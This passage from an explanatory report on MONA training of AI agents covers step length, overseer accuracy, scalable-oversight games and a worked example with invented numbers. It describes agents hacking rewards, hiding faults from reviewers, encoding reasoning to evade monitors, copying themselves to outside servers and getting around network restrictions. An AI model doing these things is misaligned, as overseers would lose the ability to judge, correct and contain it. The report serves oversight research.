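| Spend 20 minutes copying itself to an outside server and then stop | Allowed, if the log is readable | Allowed on a literal reading, because nothing harmful has happened yet | Too long |

The backup case shows why accurate evaluation isn't enough. In MONA training, the overseer usually gives approval after the agent has acted, so a low reward makes the next deletion less likely but doesn't restore the backup. The proof case shows why containment isn't enough either. A sealed computer keeps a bad proof from doing damage, but if the overseer can't tell a good proof from a persuasive one, the agent learns to write persuasive ones.

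The three rules can be combined into one condition. This is a summary of the rules, and neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Lindner state it in this form:

$$L_{\text{useful}} \;\le\; \min\big(L_{\text{judge}},\, L_{\text{harm}}\big).$$

$L_{\text{useful}}$ is the shortest step with which training still produces a useful agent. $L_{\text{judge}}$ is the longest step the overseer can judge accurately. $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the longest step in which the agent can neither do unacceptable harm nor set up a plan for it that nobody could stop later. If the condition holds, any step length between its two sides qualifies. Lindner would choose the longest, because a longer step lets the agent discover better strategies.

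A poor overseer can break the condition in two ways. Overlooking flaws in finished work lowers $L_{\text{judge}}$, and forecasting badly raises $L_{\text{useful}}$, because the agent then needs to see more real results to learn anything. Noisy approval raised $L_{\text{useful}}$ in the gridworld, where the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

### What moves each limit

| Change | Shortest useful step | Longest step the overseer can judge | Longest step without unacceptable harm |
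|---|---|---|---|
| A more capable agent | Probably shorter, since it does more per minute | Shorter | Shorter |
| A stricter sandbox | No change, unless the task needs the blocked tools | Little change | Longer |
| Actions that people can undo | Little change | Little change | Longer |
| AI assistance for the overseer | Shorter, if forecasts improve | Longer | No change |

A sandbox limits what the agent can reach. Farquhar and colleagues mention an agent that manages a data centre's workloads inside a safe envelope, and a computer-using agent that can't fully delete files. They think such limits are sensible but doubt that sandboxing will be enough for general-purpose agents. The developer has to know which actions are dangerous, and in the real world there are usually many ways to reach the same result.

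Reversibility has a similar gap. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that a solver can often go back and fix a mistake in a mathematical argument, but a tool call may do something harder to undo, such as sending an email or deleting an essential file. A developer can restore the agent's own computer to an earlier state, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this doesn't undo effects on outside services, and that agent software often doesn't record which of those effects have already happened.

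One remedy is to hold outgoing messages and payments until the overseer has judged the step. This works if the agent doesn't need a reply before it continues. If it does need one, the point where it would wait is a natural place to end the step.

Sometimes no step size satisfies the condition. If one tool call can do unacceptable harm, shortening the step can't help, because a call is already the smallest unit of action. The developer then has to block the call or have someone approve it before it runs. In other cases, the agent may need longer steps than the overseer can judge, for example when it needs an hour per step to learn the task but the overseer can judge only 20 minutes of work. The developer can then improve the overseer, restrict the agent or choose an easier task. If none of these is possible, no step size makes myopic training both safe and useful for that agent.

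### How accuracy changes with the length of the work

The best recent evidence on $L_{\text{judge}}$ comes from research on debugging agents. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin et al., 2026) gave seven language models the records of failed runs and asked each model to find the critical error, the earliest step whose correction could have turned the failure into a success. An answer counted as correct only if it named that exact step. The last column gives the average of the seven models' scores, calculated from the individual results.

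| Source of the failed runs | Average steps per run | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WhoAndWhen, generated by an algorithm | 9 | 40% |
| GAIA, research questions | 29 | 30% |
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 29 | 46% |
| WhoAndWhen, made by hand | 52 | 18% |
| WebShop | 52 | 22% |
| ALFWorld | 60 | 13% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repair | 120 | 14% |

Accuracy was much lower for runs of 50 steps or more than for shorter ones, but length does not explain all of the difference. The models did better on the customer service runs than on the shortest runs, which were a third as long. The test also gets harder with length simply because a longer run contains more wrong answers. A random guess would be right about 11% of the time in a run of nine steps and less than 1% in a run of 120. Relative to guessing, the models did better on longer runs.

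People also found the longer runs harder to judge. Three annotators marked the critical errors in each run, and their agreement was 0.91 for customer service and 0.67 for software repair, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The software runs were about four times as long, but they also contained a lot of code, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

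Within a single dataset, the evidence is mixed. The method in *DeFA* (2026) found the exact step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps but only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which used a small model, found no clear relationship between length and accuracy for algorithm-generated runs. Very long records of handmade runs were particularly difficult because irrelevant material obscured the error.

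Finding an error in a run known to have failed also differs from approving a step. Fan and colleagues studied a task closer to approval, in which human experts rated 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or harmful. Two experts who rated the same step independently agreed 89.1% of the time, while three leading language models agreed with the experts' final ratings only 67% to 72% of the time. Fan and colleagues tested 20 models on the task and found a strong bias towards positive ratings and difficulty telling exploration from error. An overseer with this bias would approve harmless-looking preparations too readily.

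These runs averaged only about 3 to 16 steps, so length alone doesn't explain the confusion. In longer runs, errors can take a long time to show. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 1,794 coding runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later. If a step ends before the symptoms appear, the overseer has to recognise the error from the action itself.

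Agents also correct many of their own mistakes. Qi and colleagues counted 381 errors in 50 failed runs, and the agents later repaired 62% of the non-critical ones. An overseer who judges every call will see many errors that the agent was about to fix, whereas a longer step gives the agent time to fix them first. Accuracy may therefore fall with very short steps as well as very long ones, so a developer should test both.

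### What AI assistance adds

Lindner expects developers to combine MONA with amplified oversight, in which AI systems help the overseer. It is also called scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines as protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. In debate, for instance, two models argue for opposite answers and the overseer picks the winner. In self-critique, a model points out flaws in its own work.

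A simple form of assistance is to have a model check every call in a long step, while still giving the agent one reward for the whole step. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this on 400 runs of a simulated support desk, some with a planted fault. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A model that saw only the customer's request and the reply couldn't detect these faults, because it saw exactly the same text for the corresponding clean runs. It flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, and flagged the corresponding clean runs just as often. When told to check each step of the run, the same model flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

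The support desk was simple and the faults were not designed to deceive, so the perfect score won't carry over to a capable agent that hides its work. But the experiment shows that $L_{\text{judge}}$ depends on how the overseer reads a step as well as on the step's length.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the agent is more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games in which one player, Houdini, tries to defeat oversight and the other, the Guard, tries to stop Houdini. In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a flaw in a program that must still pass its original tests, and the Guard inspects the program. In Debate, the Guard judges a three-round argument between two models. Mafia is a party game about finding a hidden traitor, and Wargames simulates an AI trying to escape from a company.

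From the results, Engels and colleagues calculated Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a difference in rating predicts how often each player wins:

$$p(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}} .$$

$E_G$ and $E_H$ are the two players' ratings in the game. Engels and colleagues compared these with the models' general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the Guard's. They also allowed a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. With the best number of links, the estimated success rates were as follows.

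| Game | Success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks best partly because a judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time. It is more encouraging that better judges succeeded more often and that better debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, stronger models gained more as attackers than as Guards, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. The working backdoors were no harder to detect.

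Engels and colleagues varied the models' ability but not the amount of work the Guard had to judge, so their estimates can't be converted into minutes or tool calls. The estimates do suggest that $L_{\text{judge}}$ will shrink as the agent's ability grows relative to its overseer's, unless the assistance improves too. Developers most need a comparison of one overseer with and without assistance on steps of several lengths, which none of these studies includes.

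The only guidance so far is a guess, made in a comment under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues. The commenter, who suggested that people rate reasoning traces passage by passage, also proposed that AI debaters help them, for example by pointing out that an impressive passage only rephrases one from 50,000 tokens earlier. The commenter thought such a system would be hard to exploit as long as the agent was not superhuman and the trace stayed below a million tokens. At 2,000 tokens per turn, as in the SWE-bench runs mentioned earlier, a million tokens is about 500 turns.

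### A procedure for finding the limits

Lindner suggested that developers combine threat modelling (working out how a model could cause harm on a given timescale) with tests of how well their oversight works on different timescales. He imagined a range of step lengths that developers are certain are safe, and a range of longer steps that only experiments suggest are safe. The following procedure fills in his outline with methods from the studies above.

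The developer first lists the harms that the agent's tools make possible and estimates the shortest time the agent would need to complete each one. The list should include preparations, such as copying credentials, that would let a later step do harm nobody could stop. The estimates should come from the agent's own attempts in a closed test environment, because a person's speed is a poor guide to the agent's. The shortest time on the list, reduced by a safety margin, is $L_{\text{harm}}$.

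To find $L_{\text{judge}}$, the developer plants flaws in good work and checks, at several step lengths, whether the overseer notices them. Each flawed step needs a matching version without the flaw, as in Mohammadi's experiment, because otherwise an overseer who flags everything would seem excellent. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes nine ways to spoil a good run for this purpose, including corrupting a tool's input, cutting the run off halfway and padding it with useless steps. Padding tests whether a judge prefers longer work even when it is no better, which would be a particular problem when comparing step sizes.

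The number of tests matters too. After zero false alarms in 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 3.6%, by Mohammadi's calculation. To show that an overseer misses fewer than 1% of flaws of some type, a developer would need to test it on about 370 steps with such flaws and find no misses.

How often the overseer has to notice a flaw depends on the rewards. Let $d$ be the share of flawed steps that the overseer flags and $f$ the share of clean steps. Suppose an unnoticed flaw raises the reward by $G$, and every flagged step loses $P$ and any gain from the flaw. Compared with honest work, the flaw then changes the agent's expected reward by

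$$(1-d)\,G - (d-f)\,P .$$

Training discourages the flaw if this is negative. A judge who flags clean and flawed steps equally often, like the one who saw only the replies, has $d = f$ and does not deter the flaw, however large the penalty. The developer should calculate this separately for each type of flaw, because training can push the agent toward the type that the overseer is worst at noticing.

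Planted flaws will probably be easier to catch than the ones that emerge in training, since training selects whatever escapes the overseer. The developer therefore also needs to train agents at several step lengths, or with several optimization horizons, on tasks where a hidden evaluation measures the true quality of the work. The held-out tests in the MONA coding experiment were such an evaluation. If measured reward keeps rising with the step length while the hidden score falls, the agent has found something the overseer misses. The shortest length with an acceptable hidden score is $L_{\text{useful}}$. As with Heath's gridworld runs, the developer can conclude little from an absence of hacking unless the agents train long enough to learn the task and the range includes steps long enough for a hack.

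All of this applies only to the agent that the developer tested. A judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that they can't in general be carried over from one agent to another. The paper recommends auditing a random sample of the judge's verdicts and monitoring the results continuously, but it doesn't test this protocol on real agents with live language-model judges. An agent also changes during training, so the developer should continue the audits until training ends and repeat the full procedure for each new model.

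### A worked example

In this example, an agent repairs faults in an online shop's software, and a typical repair takes it four hours. All the numbers are invented.

The developer first checks how quickly the agent could cause harm. With full access, the agent could delete the live customer database in ten seconds or email customer data to an outsider in five minutes, so no step long enough to be useful would be safe. The developer therefore removes the agent's access to the live database and holds its outgoing emails until the overseer has judged the step. In tests, the fastest remaining way for the agent to cause serious harm is to get around the network restrictions, which takes it two hours. The developer halves this for safety, so $L_{\text{harm}}$ is 60 minutes.

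Of the planted flaws, the overseer has the most trouble with repairs that hide a fault instead of fixing it. A step with such a flaw gains 0.5 if the overseer misses it and loses 0.5 if the overseer flags it.

| Step length | Flawed and clean steps flagged, overseer alone | Agent's gain from the flaw | Flawed and clean steps flagged, with AI assistance | Agent's gain from the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
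| 15 minutes | 80% and 6% | −0.27 | 92% and 4% | −0.40 |
| 30 minutes | 62% and 8% | −0.08 | 85% and 6% | −0.32 |
| 60 minutes | 45% and 10% | +0.10 | 70% and 8% | −0.16 |
| 120 minutes | 30% and 14% | +0.27 | 50% and 12% | +0.06 |

Of the lengths tested, the longest at which the flaw doesn't pay is 30 minutes without assistance and 60 minutes with it.

The developer then trains an agent at each length, with the assisted overseer, and checks the repairs against hidden tests. The last column shows how much time the overseer spends on one run. Each approval takes four minutes to recall the context and think about what comes next, plus six minutes for every hour of new work. For a task of length $T$ and steps of length $L$, both in minutes, the total is

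$$\frac{T}{L}\,(4 + 0.1\,L) = \frac{4T}{L} + 0.1\,T .$$

| Step length | Measured reward | Success on hidden tests | Oversight per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.48 | 45% | 216 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 0.60 | 56% | 88 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 0.74 | 70% | 56 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 0.81 | 74% | 40 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 0.88 | 63% | 32 minutes |
| 240 minutes | 0.93 | 41% | 28 minutes |

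The company needs a success rate of at least 65%, so the shortest useful step in the test is 30 minutes. With AI assistance, the condition is $30 \le \min(60, 60)$, so steps of 30 to 60 minutes qualify. Without assistance, only a 30-minute step qualifies, and only narrowly. Moving from 30 to 60 minutes would raise the success rate by four percentage points and save 16 minutes of oversight per run, but it would halve the agent's loss from hiding a fault. A developer who suspects that the planted flaws were too easy to find should stay at 30 minutes.

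With 30-minute steps, 10,000 training runs need about 9,300 hours of oversight, compared with 36,000 hours for five-minute steps. A developer would probably have a model give most approvals and have people check a sample. Checking 2% would take people 187 hours with 30-minute steps and 720 hours with five-minute steps. The formula also assumes that the overseer remembers earlier work. An overseer who rereads the whole log before each approval would read 18 hours of log per run with 30-minute steps and 98 hours with five-minute steps.

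Suppose a new model replaces the agent and gets around the network restrictions in 40 minutes. With the same safety margin, $L_{\text{harm}}$ is 20 minutes. The new model also learns faster, but its shortest useful step in a fresh set of training runs is 25 minutes. No step length is now both safe and useful, even if the overseer can still judge an hour of work. Before training the new model, the developer could strengthen the network restrictions, or improve the overseer's forecasts until 20-minute steps are long enough to produce a useful agent.

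### When to use the method at all

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training current systems with MONA. They thought the systems were too weak, and their uses too low in stakes, to justify the likely loss of performance. They recommended that developers first put more effort into monitoring for reward hacking. They expected that monitoring would eventually stop being enough, and wanted to explore MONA before anyone needed it.

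They made an exception for developers who care about a particular safety property, can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures, and don't trust their monitor to catch all of them. Based on the loan experiment, they also warned that if a monitor's verdict is part of the reward, a developer should not optimize over the full horizon unless the developer can accept that the agent may learn to encode its reasoning.

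They also said the general advice should change if models look capable of replicating themselves. Developers should then presume that important reward hacks will go undetected or that nobody will be able to fix them. MONA may then be necessary, though not sufficient.

This advice is in some tension with the rule about accurate evaluation. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA most valuable when outcome evaluations are imperfect and developers don't trust their ability to evaluate the agent's steps along the way. But Farquhar and colleagues also want each step to be small enough to evaluate accurately. These positions are compatible only if developers can judge a step in isolation better than they can judge its part in a long plan. The tests on planted flaws would show whether this is true for a given overseer. If the overseer does badly at every step size, MONA still removes the incentive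 from later rewards, but it trains the agent on approval that is a poor guide to whether a step is good.

No developer appears to have announced since then that it trains agents with MONA or limits their optimization horizon for safety. But the reasons for waiting have weakened, because coding agents have repeatedly hacked their evaluations and the incident at Hugging Face involved real systems outside the test. Many of those hacks happened within runs that received a single score, so a developer using MONA against them would first have to divide the runs into steps and find an overseer who could judge each one.
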